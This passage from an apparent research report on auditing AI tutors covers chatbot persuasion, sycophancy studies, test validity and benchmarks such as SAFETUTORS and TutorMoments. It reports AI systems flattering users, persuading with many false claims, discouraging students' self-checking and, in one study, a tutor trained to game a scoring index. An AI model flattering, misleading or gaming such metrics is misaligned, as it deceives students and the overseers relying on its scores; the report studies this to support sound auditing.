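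These effects are about as large as those of the Chinese textbooks, but the similarity is misleading. The writing experiment measured opinions within minutes, on a question that few people feel strongly about, while Cantoni and colleagues measured the textbooks' effects years later.

Chatbots can move opinions further when they openly argue a case. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. After conversations averaging nine minutes, people had moved 9.4 points towards that position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. In a follow-up with one model a month later, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained. If the average shift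 faded at that rate, three or four points would be left.

Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The fact-heavy arguments were also less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were wrong. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

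In these experiments, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved people's views 3.5 points further than the August 2024 release, but a smaller share of its claims were accurate. A school using "GPT-4o" in both school years would have had no obvious reason to think anything had changed.

Arguing with a chatbot does little to protect people from being persuaded by it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion contest and elite debaters, including four world champions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots arguing from a political stance shifted attitudes among 336 participants, though some people with extreme views seemed to become more committed to those views when the chatbot disagreed.

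Most of this research is about opinions on policy, which people may change more readily than their moral values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested moral judgements. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). A chatbot then tried to make lenient judgements stricter and strict judgements more lenient. On average, the lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. The strict ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and were 7.0 two weeks later.

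The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which leaves room for doubt about its effect. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time anyway (regression to the mean). Ratings for the comparison scenarios, which participants discussed with a neutral chatbot, started near the middle, at 5.4, so they would show less of this pattern. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. A better test would have the chatbot push half of the strict ratings even higher.

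### Does flattery make people more extreme?

A tutor that agrees with everyone is a different problem, and the evidence on it conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. They also had 800 adults discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more candid one. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right and half a point lower for willingness to apologise or make amends than those who talked to the candid one. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

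Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, ranging from investing money to supporting public policies, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The AI favoured the user's side, offering 63% more arguments for it than against. Yet people who had started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the AI would drive people with opposing leanings further apart.

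Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, somewhat flattering chatbot with no chatbot. Both findings could be right, since even a biased chatbot may mention something the user hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI more flattering, the benefit shrank until it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The subject may also matter, because an AI can explain the facts in an investment problem but gets only one side's account of a quarrel between friends.

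Political topics are closer to a civics lesson, but the evidence on them is less clear. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Despite the title, Conlon and Schwardmann interpret the results as showing that standard models did not affect political attitudes, and that chatbots researchers had made especially flattering or disagreeable did so only occasionally.

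For a school, the right comparison depends on what the tutor replaces. A mildly flattering tutor might broaden the views of students who would otherwise have thought about nuclear power on their own, but narrow the views of those who would have argued about it with classmates.

### When is influence illegitimate?

Schools deliberately teach values such as telling the truth, taking turns and respecting other people's property, and few parents complain. A shift in students' values therefore can't show by itself that a tutor has done harm. People who worry about manipulation or indoctrination usually point to a hidden aim, a change of mind that bypassed reasons, a narrower range of views or no chance to dissent. Each of these tests works in some cases and fails in others.

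The slanted writing assistant clearly had a hidden aim, because the researchers did not tell participants which side it favoured. Concealment also matters in practice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that chatbots were worse at talking people out of misconceptions after the researchers warned participants that the AI was biased against their party. But a tutor can lean to one side because of the text its model learned from, without anyone having a hidden aim. That tutor would pass the test, even though its students would be no better off than if someone had planned the slant.

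A better question seems to be whether a student changed her mind for reasons she could examine. A list of facts meets this test only if she has the time and means to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-heavy chatbots appear to offer such reasons, since they used evidence rather than tricks, but no fifteen-year-old can check 22 claims in nine minutes. A more serious problem is that much moral education comes before reasons. A five-year-old learns not to hit other children through habit and example, long before she could defend the rule, and a strict version of the test would rule out this ordinary nursery school teaching. The test makes more sense for older students and for questions on which informed adults disagree.

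Narrowing the range of students' views can be good, as when a science lesson corrects a misconception. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 adults who believed myths about psychology, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. A short dialogue with an AI tutor reduced those beliefs more than a textbook passage did, and reducing them was the purpose. A test for narrowing is therefore useful only once somebody has decided which questions are open, and people often disagree about that. For example, a biology teacher and a creationist parent won't agree on whether a tutor that teaches evolution has narrowed students' views.

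The chance to dissent is the easiest of these to build into a tutor, which could invite students to object and never mark them down for it. Students in the Chinese politics course had to learn the textbook for an exam, but they could find other views online and knew that the Communist Party shaped what they were reading. Their attitudes still moved in the direction the government wanted. Freedom to disagree helps only students who notice that there is something to disagree with, and most users of the slanted writing assistant didn't notice its slant. A teenager who does object may also have to argue with software that can beat champion debaters.

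The definition of value steering draws on the first two tests. It covers unplanned as well as planned slant, because a vendor can't have openly stated an educational aim for a slant it never noticed. A narrow range of views or a lack of room for dissent gives an auditor grounds to look more closely, but neither is conclusive.

People will still disagree about whether a country's schools ought to make students trust its officials. Cantoni and colleagues observe that their results support both those who fear that the state can indoctrinate students and those who hope that schools can teach civic values. An audit can measure how far students' attitudes moved and establish whether anyone disclosed the aim, but it can't settle that disagreement.

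### What a school year might do

A limited search found no study that measured how an AI tutor changed students' values over a term or longer. The closest experiments are about facts rather than values, or about something other than teaching. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, talking with an AI reduced belief in myths more than reading the textbook did. That difference was still present after ten days but had disappeared by two months, when both groups still believed the myths less than people who had chatted with the AI about unrelated topics.

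*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences about getting emotional support from AI shifted, even among people who had not chosen to talk about personal matters. These are attitudes to the chatbot itself, which may change more easily than moral or political views. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people's uptake of a chatbot's advice rose slightly with each session, by about 0.08 SD. If students also come to trust a tutor more with use, a slant in its answers that had little effect early in the school year might have more by the end.

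Students might learn to discount a tutor's flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users come to expect flattery and adjust for it. In their experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after AI advice. Multiplying a shift measured after nine minutes by the number of lessons would not reliably estimate a year's effect, because the shifts could add up, fade between lessons or provoke resistance.

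Teenagers may also respond differently from the adults in these experiments. They may be easier to influence because they know less and have held their opinions for less time. But they spend their days with teachers, friends and parents who will contradict the tutor, whereas someone in an online experiment uses the model alone. In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the model to change people's minds. The results show what a tutor could do if instructed to persuade, but much less about the effect of an ordinary tutor explaining the causes of a war.

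### When a government chooses the tutor

In December 2025, El Salvador's government and Elon Musk's company xAI announced a plan to bring the Grok chatbot to more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools within two years. With a single supplier, any slant in the model or its instructions could reach most of a generation at once, and students would have no second tutor in school to compare it with. The agreement is not evidence that Grok steers students. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an earlier model, Grok-3, moved people by 9.05 points when instructed to persuade them, compared with 11.76 for the newer GPT-4o.

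The choice of model could matter more in some lessons than in others. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) compares political slant in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with that in a ChatGPT model. It sorts their answers into 11 subject areas, because propaganda concentrated in a field such as geopolitics could influence users more. A ministry that tested a tutor only on mathematics would miss a slant in its geopolitics answers.

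In some countries, the content a tutor is required to teach may matter more than the model it runs on. The China Story's *The Changing 'Dream' in the Classroom* reports that a National Textbook Commission has overseen the writing of China's school textbooks since 2017, with a plan to replace local versions by 2020. The Ministry of Education said the new books would "adhere to the correct political direction". A tutor built to match those books would teach with the same aims, and could also answer a student's doubts one by one.

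How a government introduces a tutor also affects whether researchers can measure the tutor's effects. Cantoni and colleagues could estimate the effect of the politics course because some provinces adopted it years before others. El Salvador's two-year schedule could allow a similar comparison if students at schools still waiting for Grok answer the same questions about their values and beliefs as students who already have it.

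## Which tests measure independent reasoning

Comparing schools that have an AI tutor with schools still waiting for one is only as useful as the test their students take. If pupils who used the tutor score five marks higher on a factorising quiz, the school doesn't yet know whether they can factorise without the tutor, whether they could solve a problem unlike those on the quiz, or whether they will remember any of it by the summer.

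### From a score to a claim

For testing specialists, whether a test measures independent reasoning is a question of validity. The joint testing standards of three American professional bodies, for education research, psychology and educational measurement, define validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this definition into a procedure. The tester writes down every step between the students' answers and the conclusion drawn from them, then checks the evidence for each step.

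Kane argues that we can validate a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, but not the test itself. A quiz may be good enough for deciding what to teach tomorrow but useless for deciding whether to keep an AI tutor. Kane adds that stronger claims need more evidence.

An audit needs to support the claim that a tutor has lastingly changed what students can work out alone, on problems beyond those it taught. To support this claim with quiz marks, auditors have to show that the marking was sound, that students would do about as well on a different set of questions, that the questions reflect what students can do with unfamiliar problems, and that the tutor caused the difference. Independent reasoning also includes being willing to try and able to judge one's own answer, which marks alone don't measure.

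Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students, as opposed to luck with the questions or the day. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of questions. If scores on any two questions have an average correlation of r, a test of k questions has a reliability of about

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With an r of 0.15, a single question has a reliability of 0.15, ten questions reach 0.64 and twenty reach 0.78. Luck adds to the spread of scores, and effect sizes are divided by that spread, so an unreliable test makes effects look smaller. The observed effect size is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A true loss of 0.25 SD would appear as 0.22 SD on twenty questions, 0.20 SD on ten and 0.10 SD on one, so a harmful tutor can look fairly safe on a short test.

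| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead | Reliability | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with the tutor on | What student and software produce together | Scores rise when the software does more of the work | Can be high, but describes the pair | Describing practice only |
| Next question without help | Whether a student can repeat a skill minutes later | One familiar question, and some students ask for help again | Very low for one student, good for averages over thousands | Early warning |
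| End-of-unit test | Learning of the taught material | Recent practice and questions like the tutor's own raise scores | Fairly high with 20 or more questions | Starting point for the delayed test |
| Delayed unaided test | What students still know weeks later | Students leave, and later teaching can hide a difference | Depends mainly on length | Main outcome |
| New kinds of problem | Using an idea in an unfamiliar setting | Very hard questions leave no room to detect harm | Often lower, because the questions vary more | Main outcome |
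| Course grades | General standing in a course | Homework done with AI counts, and grading on a curve hides a general decline | Varies between teachers | Background check |
| Standard critical-thinking tests | General skill in judging arguments | Too distant from a term's work in one subject | Depends on the test and the students | Optional, for long and broad use |
| Accuracy of self-assessment | Whether students know when they are wrong | Lower confidence can look like better judgement | Low with few questions | Alongside the main outcome |
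| Persistence | Willingness to keep trying | Boredom or annoyance can look like giving up | Uncertain from week to week | Alongside the main outcome |
| Self-reports | Enjoyment and confidence | Students can mistake ease for learning | Can be consistent and still wrong | Finding complaints to follow up |
| Coded chat logs | How students work with the tutor | Students who already understand more write better messages | Trained coders can agree well | Explaining results |
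| Brain recordings | Activity during a task | Less activity has several possible meanings | Uncertain in small studies | Research only |

### The next question without help

Khan Academy, an American education non-profit, judges changes to its AI tutor, Khanmigo, partly by next-item correctness. This measures whether a student who has had help with one problem gets the next problem on the same skill right, in the same session and without Khanmigo. *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* reports that giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers raised next-item correctness by 3.4% across 608,000 conversations. Offering a short review of earlier skills the student hadn't mastered raised it by 2.7% across 1.36 million. Khan Academy adopts a change if the new version has a better than 95% chance of beating the old one and doesn't worsen other measures, such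 as how often Khanmigo gives answers away.

Checking whether a student can solve the next problem without the tutor is far better than counting correct answers with the tutor on, and with so many students it gives results quickly. But the next problem tests the same skill a few minutes later, when the student may still remember the worked steps, so Khan Academy goes too far in calling this a direct measure of independent learning transfer.

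The measure can also mislead when students ask for help again. Suppose that after talking to the old version, 60 of 100 students try the next problem alone and 42 get it right, a success rate of 70%. With the new version, more students ask for help, so only 40 of 100 try the problem alone and 32 get it right, a rate of 80%. The rate rises even though fewer students solve the problem by themselves. Counting every request for help as a failure would give rates of 42% and 32%, which show the decline. Khan Academy does not specify in its description which method it uses.

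In *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations*, Khan Academy researchers Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues (2025) examined the use of their organization's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in six US school districts. Students used the tutor again on about two-thirds of the problems that followed a tutoring conversation.

Even a clean measure of immediate success may be misleading about later learning. *E-TRIALS* (2025) describes an experiment on a computer-based learning platform that compared feedback closely tied to the problem with feedback from a different context. Students who received feedback from a different context tended to do better immediately afterwards and worse later on. Both trends could be due to chance, but they illustrate how a change in teaching could raise immediate scores and lower later ones, even though the two were highly correlated in this experiment. The correlation arises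 because strong students do well on both, so it doesn't mean that a change in teaching will move both scores in the same direction.

A school cannot infer how much students will learn by the end of the year from a few percent increase in how often they answer the next question correctly. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) estimates Khanmigo's benefit over a school year at 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, similar to the gain from Khan Academy practice without AI.

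### Later tests and new problems

An unaided test taken weeks later comes closest to measuring independent reasoning, provided that it includes some new kinds of questions. A pupil who has practised factorising x² + 5x + 6 will find x² + 7x + 12 familiar. Asking her for the other side of a rectangle with an area of x² + 7x + 12 and one side of x + 3 tests whether she recognises the same idea in another form. Asking her why x² + x + 1 can't be factorised using whole numbers tests whether she understands the method, since she must see that no two whole numbers both multiply to 1 and add to 1. If a tutor has been finding the numbers for her, she will probably lose more marks on the last two questions than on the first.

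Good test questions that are new to both groups are hard to write. The tutor may already have covered a question with its students, leaving it new only to the comparison group. The questions may also be too hard. If the comparison group averages one mark out of ten, the tutor group can't score much lower, so the test will miss harm. Someone other than the vendor should write the questions, since tests made for a study tend to inflate a product's effect.

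In the British LearnLM trial, LearnLM's lead over written hints was much smaller on the next unit than on an immediate retry, which shows how much the choice of question matters. The trial's paper, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, also reports whether pupils got any of the follow-up questions right. This standard is more generous because it gives credit for a second attempt.

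How long to wait before testing is partly a guess, since the exam losses in Strömberg and colleagues' Chinese data built up slowly. A month seems a reasonable first delay. By then students will have forgotten much of what they only half learned, and most will still be in the same class. After a longer wait, more students will have left, and a teacher may have retaught the topic to everyone.

### Judging one's own answer and being willing to try

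To reason independently, students need to notice their own wrong answers without a tutor's help. Auditors can test this easily by asking students how sure they are after each answer. If a student's average confidence is 80% and she gets 60% of the questions right, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A student who reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right is not overconfident on average, but she can't tell which of her answers are wrong. Auditors should therefore also check whether students are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

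General impressions are much weaker evidence. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (Yunus, Gay and Lee, 2025) describes an exam-revision chatbot at a vocational institute in Singapore. Lecturers reported that it made students more confident, but overall results did not improve significantly.

To measure persistence, auditors can include a few hard but solvable problems with a skip button, like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and record who skips them. Time spent is harder to interpret because a student may spend some of it daydreaming. Students should get these problems on an ordinary test day, well after they last used the tutor, so that auditors don't mistake annoyance at losing it for a lack of persistence.

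Standard critical-thinking tests, such as the Watson-Glaser, measure how well people spot assumptions and judge whether conclusions follow. Their great advantage is that no tutor vendor wrote them. But a term of algebra tutoring would affect scores only if it changed students' thinking very broadly, so unchanged scores would be weak evidence that the tutor was harmless. These tests make more sense when students use a tutor in several subjects for a year or more.

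Every school already has course grades, but they can hide a decline in independent reasoning. In Strömberg and colleagues' data, homework scores rose about as much as exam scores fell, so a grade that weighted the two equally would hardly have changed. A department that grades on a curve gives out the same share of top grades every year, even if every student is getting worse.

Brain recordings get more attention than they deserve as tests of independent reasoning. In their essay-writing study, Kosmyna and colleagues also recorded electrical brain activity and reported weaker connectivity in people writing with the chatbot, which is roughly what one would expect if software did part of the writing. The recordings don't show whether those people could write a good essay alone a month later, and asking them to write one would be a cheaper test.

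### What chat logs can add

Chat logs cover every student who uses a tutor and require no extra testing. Weatherholtz and colleagues sorted Khanmigo conversations by how the student took part. A passive student types "yes" or "idk", or tries to get the tutor to give the answer. An active student follows the tutor's steps, and a constructive student explains her thinking or asks a pointed question. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.67 to 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and a language model agreed with one of them at 0.69 to 0.80. The model labelled 72% of all the conversations passive and under 1% constructive.

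Weatherholtz and colleagues found that students were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to get the next problem right after an active conversation than after a passive one, and about 10 points more likely after a constructive one. They compared each student with the same student at other times, which removes stable differences in ability. But a student who already partly understands a problem can explain her thinking more easily, so the explanation may be as much a sign of understanding as a cause of it.

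Agreement between coders shows only that they apply the labels consistently. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) calls for "close-the-loop validity", evidence that the labelled behaviour is associated with better learning. Even a label that passes this check can't replace a test, because students and vendors may change how they write once they know which messages look good.

### How many ChatGPT experiments measure learning?

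A 2025 review by Deng and colleagues pooled 62 experiments and put ChatGPT's average benefit for learning at about 0.70 SD. In *ChatGPT in education. An effect in search of a cause*, Weidlich and colleagues (2025) checked a subset of these experiments for three things: an exact description of what students did with ChatGPT, a comparable control group whose activity was also described, and a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority of the experiments had all three. Weidlich and colleagues conclude that the pooled figure may overstate or understate ChatGPT's benefits, and that nobody can yet confidently attribute the gains to ChatGPT.

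In *Color Me Confounded*, a follow-up that Weidlich also worked on, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) examined all 63 comparisons in the pooled experiments. They judged that 41 measured learning directly, 14 measured something else, such as motivation or students' own sense of what they had learned, and one was unclear. In the remaining seven, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. In a translation study, for example, one group translated the test passage with ChatGPT and the other had to do it by hand.

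Lawson and colleagues also checked whether both groups had similar teaching methods, practice and study time. Only six comparisons clearly met all three conditions, and 20 clearly failed at least one. There was too little information to judge the other 37. ChatGPT users learned significantly more in 27 of the comparisons that measured learning directly, but only one of those 27 was clearly fair.

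*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of conversational tutors. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported any result for the learner or the task. Even fewer studies tested whether learning lasted or carried over to new problems.

### Testing the tutor instead of the student

Measures of a tutor's own behaviour are popular because they need no students. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, released *TutorMoments* as a preview in August 2026. It tests whether a model helps and holds back at the right moments. Zhang, Ross and colleagues, who describe the test in *When Help is Unhelpful*, started from transcripts of 462 sessions, nearly all in mathematics, between human tutors and American children in grades 2 to 7. In 122 of these, experienced teachers marked moments when the tutor should have made the problem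 easier or asked the child to think harder. The researchers stop a transcript at one of these moments and have an AI model take over as the tutor for three turns, while another model plays the child. They then use a language model to classify what the AI tutor did, and compare that with what most of the teachers recommended.

One study tested seven models on 520 tutoring moments. With only a general instruction to tutor well, the models pushed the child to think harder, without also helping too much, in 2% to 22% of the moments that called for it. When the instructions spelled out the trade-off, the range rose to 40–83%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 5% to 53% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from 21% to 83%. Human tutors managed 18%, but the teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better, so this isn't evidence that the models teach better than people.

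The scores are rough. When several teachers judged whether a moment called for harder thinking, they all agreed only 63% of the time. The automatic scorer found just 55% of the pushes for harder thinking that teachers had noted. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the scorer, so it graded its own tutoring, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may favour their own output. Still, the large effect of the instructions is useful to auditors because it means a vendor can change a tutor's behaviour drastically without changing the model.

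SAFETUTORS, the March 2026 benchmark from Hazra and colleagues, tests how tutors respond to awkward requests. It covers 48 risks under 11 headings, such as false information, weaker self-checking and dependence on the tutor. The researchers turned existing science and mathematics problems into 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations. In the conversations, the student begins with a genuine problem and then presses, over five to eight turns, for help a tutor shouldn't give. Three language models vote on whether the tutor's replies are harmful. When two doctoral students with teaching experience checked a sample of replies, the agreement score was 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

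Hazra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and ten open models, most of them already dated. On single questions, GPT-5-mini gave false or one-sided information in only 4% to 12% of the cases designed to provoke it, depending on the subject. But it discouraged students from evaluating their own work in 66% to 73% of the cases about self-checking. In the longer conversations, it did so in more than 90% of these cases in every subject.

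In the best-known result from SAFETUTORS, "pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7% on single questions to 77.8% in longer conversations. That result covers only one of the 11 categories of harm, the one for over-trust, dependence and emotional attachment. Averaged over all 11, harm rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, while false information fell from 61% to 12%. The researchers wrote the longer conversations to escalate, so the increase shows how models respond to a persistent student more than how they behave in ordinary long lessons.

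Good behaviour on these benchmarks doesn't prove that students learn more. Hazra and colleagues give the example of a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks whether x is 2. They count a tutor as unsafe if it says no and then works through the solution to x = 5. Yet a ban on immediate answers would have ruled out the chatbot that taught better in Cao and colleagues' trial. Ai2 says its scores measure what the tutor does, not what a student learns.

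A developer can also train a tutor to score well without teaching well. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, built an index of how well a tutor's lesson plans suit a particular student, on a scale from −1 to 1. They trained a model to raise the scores of the weakest plans. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but the average rating from trained educators, who didn't know which plans were which, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The trained model had repeated the highest-scoring choices through all five activities in each plan. The index scored each choice separately and averaged the results, so it didn't penalize repetition. In Kane's terms, evidence that an index describes tutors well doesn't make it valid as a training target. Auditors who use such tests should keep some questions secret from vendors.

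### Do unaided tests undervalue work with AI?

Some teachers and employers will object that students will have AI for the rest of their lives, so testing them without it is like testing an accountant without a spreadsheet. The objection has some force, because an unaided exam can't show whether a student asks a chatbot good questions or notices when it is wrong. A tutor that taught those skills well would get no credit for it.

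A student's score with AI help can't replace a score without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, the players who did best with AI help tended to do worse alone. An audit should treat working with AI and working alone as two abilities and test both.

All students, including those who never had the tutor, would first take the unaided test. On another day, they would work on similar problems with the same general chatbot. The researchers would set the chatbot to make occasional mistakes, warn students that it does, and have it answer the problems by itself. If the chatbot scores 80% alone and students using it score 79%, the students have added nothing, even if their work looks polished. A score of 88% because they caught its mistakes would show a skill worth teaching.

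A tutor might improve one ability and weaken the other. A school could reasonably accept that trade-off for formatting a bibliography but not for following an argument. Auditors should report the two scores separately, because an average would hide the trade-off from the people deciding whether to accept it.

### A minimum set of measures

An audit could get most of what it needs from a 24-question paper, written independently in equivalent versions. Students would take one version before they get the tutor, another at the end of the unit and a third about a month later, always without AI. The minimum set would be:

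- Twelve questions of the kind the tutor taught, because a tutor that leaves students worse at the taught material has failed at its basic job.
- Twelve questions that use the same ideas in unfamiliar ways, because this is where auditors are most likely to see whether the tutor did the students' thinking. With the correlation assumed earlier, each set of twelve would have a reliability of about 0.68 and the whole paper about 0.81.
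- A confidence rating after every answer, which takes seconds and shows whether students can tell when they are wrong.
- Two or three hard extra problems with a skip button, scored separately, because a student may keep a skill and lose the willingness to use it.
- A separate session in which every student has the same chatbot, so that the audit gives credit for skilled work with AI.

Next-question results, chat logs and behaviour tests are better for catching problems early, because a vendor can use them within days of changing a tutor, whereas the delayed test takes at least a month. If the results are bad, auditors should test students sooner than planned, but good results shouldn't outweigh lower scores on the delayed test. A school that can use only one measure should choose the delayed test and include the unfamiliar problems.

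## Which measures detect a shift in values

An auditor can use an algebra test to show that a tutor has weakened students' reasoning, because everyone agrees on the answers. People don't agree on whether a country should build more nuclear power stations, so if a class becomes more supportive of nuclear power during a year with a tutor, the auditor can't mark the change right or wrong. The auditor has to find out whether the tutor caused the change, and whether students changed their minds for reasons they could examine.

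### Why values are harder to measure than skills

Children's values change as they grow up, even without a tutor. Murcia-Álvarez, Tendais and colleagues, in *The development of social values in childhood and early adolescence*, reviewed 45 papers on children aged 5 to 14. In studies of the youngest children, correlations between one survey and the next ranged from 0.18 to 0.49, so a child who cared more than others about tradition one year often didn't the next. From the age of ten, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.78. Success, status and independence also tend to matter more to children as they enter adolescence. A tutor for twelve-year-olds might therefore seem to make them more ambitious even if it had no effect, unless the auditor compares them with similar children who don't have it.

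Students also say what they think adults want to hear. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people adjust their answers when they think someone could find out, prefers a particular answer and could make them regret giving a different one. A teacher who collects named questionnaires fits that description. In 30 years of studies, the resulting error was usually below 10 percentage points. But people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by 14.2 points on average, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects some of the paper's figures. This error is therefore likely to be largest where an authoritarian government has chosen the tutor and the questions are about that government.

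If students with and without the tutor adjust their answers equally to please adults, the error cancels out when an auditor compares the two groups. However, a tutor that praises essays on one side of an issue may teach its students which answer adults want. They would then adjust their answers more than the comparison group does, and the auditor would record a change of mind that hadn't happened. Having an outsider collect the answers without names would reduce this risk but not remove it.

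### When the same question means different things

Murcia-Álvarez and colleagues suggest that children may connect power with independence, such as deciding for themselves what to do. A nine-year-old who says power is important may be thinking about choosing her own bedtime, while a sixteen-year-old may be thinking about giving orders. If so, the average scores of the two age groups would not be comparable. A question has measurement invariance when people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer, regardless of their group.

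For example, suppose students in two countries rate the statement "It is important to follow rules", and their answers follow a simple formula:

answer = starting point + 0.5 × strength of the value

Students in both countries hold the value with a strength of 4, and their average answer is a starting point plus 0.5 times that strength. In one country the starting point is 1, so the average answer is 3. In the other, the translation sounds milder and people agree with it more readily, so the starting point is 2 and the average answer is 4. An auditor would report a one-point difference in values that doesn't exist. Changes would still be comparable, because a tutor that raised the strength from 4 to 6 would raise the average by one point in either country. If the 0.5 multiplier also differed between countries, changes wouldn't be comparable either.

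This happens with real questionnaires. The European Social Survey includes 21 questions based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes earlier analyses that could separate only seven values in the answers. For those seven, the slopes matched across countries but the starting points did not, so comparing national averages may not be meaningful. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* is more positive about three of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, but advises against comparing cultures' average scores on the main questionnaire for moral values.

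An audit that randomly assigns students within one school mostly avoids this problem at the start. But the tutor can change how students understand a question. After a term on nuclear power, "safe" might mean "causes few deaths per unit of electricity" to students who used the tutor and "cannot explode" to those who didn't. Auditors could check for this by asking a few students from each group to explain their answers aloud.

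### What each measure would miss

General values inventories such as Schwartz's are ready to use, and Murcia-Álvarez and colleagues found that children's values have much the same structure as adults'. An inventory suits a tutor that students use in most subjects for a year or more. It would miss most changes of opinion, because a student can switch from opposing nuclear power to supporting it while caring just as much about security. Auditors of a civics tutor could consider a measure closer to the subject, such as the survey in *Measuring Democratic Values in Primary School Children*.

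Attitude questions about topics the tutor discussed are the most likely to detect a shift, but they miss shifts on any topic the auditor didn't think of. The audit also needs some questions on unrelated topics to help rule out a general change, as the questions about banks and charities did in the study of China's politics textbooks. An audit of the nuclear lessons could include questions about school uniform or animal testing.

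Students give something up when they make a behavioural choice, so they may choose more honestly than they answer a questionnaire. An auditor could let students choose which of two articles to read, or which of two charities should receive £20. But a student may choose an article because it is shorter, or a charity because a friend did. The auditor also can't tell from a single choice how strongly she feels, and would miss a change in her opinion too small to alter the choice.

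List experiments estimate how many students hold an unpopular view without identifying which students hold it. The researcher shows half the students three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and asks only how many are true of them. The other half see the same three plus "I think the government is wrong about nuclear power". If the average counts are 1.4 and 1.7, about 30% of students agree with the extra statement.

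This privacy requires a much larger sample. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question with 2,000. With 2,000 people in total across two groups, a list experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if it exceeds 20 percentage points, whereas a direct question could detect a difference of about 6. A list experiment would therefore miss nearly any effect a tutor is likely to have, and few schools should use one.

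Short written arguments show more of what students think. An auditor could give students fifteen minutes to write about nuclear power. Scorers who don't know which students used the tutor would then count the different reasons each student gives and note whether the student answers any objections. This method would miss changes in students who write too little to score, and a student who writes well may seem to have thought more than she has.

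Scoring with a language model would be cheaper but could add its own bias. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with a set of more than 25,000 argumentative essays. On some essay topics, its scoring errors for non-native English speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native.

### Paired probes of the tutor

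Auditors can also test the tutor without involving students. In a paired probe, the auditor invents two students who differ in one detail, such as their view of nuclear power, their background or their country. The auditor asks the tutor the same question as each student and compares the facts, arguments and praise in the replies. Chatbots often answer the same message differently, so the auditor should repeat each message several times and count only differences larger than this variation.

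Essay feedback is a good place to start because auditors can keep the essay the same. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders and changed only a sentence describing the student. When the models were told that a student was Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled, they gave more praise and less constructive criticism than they gave that student's counterpart.

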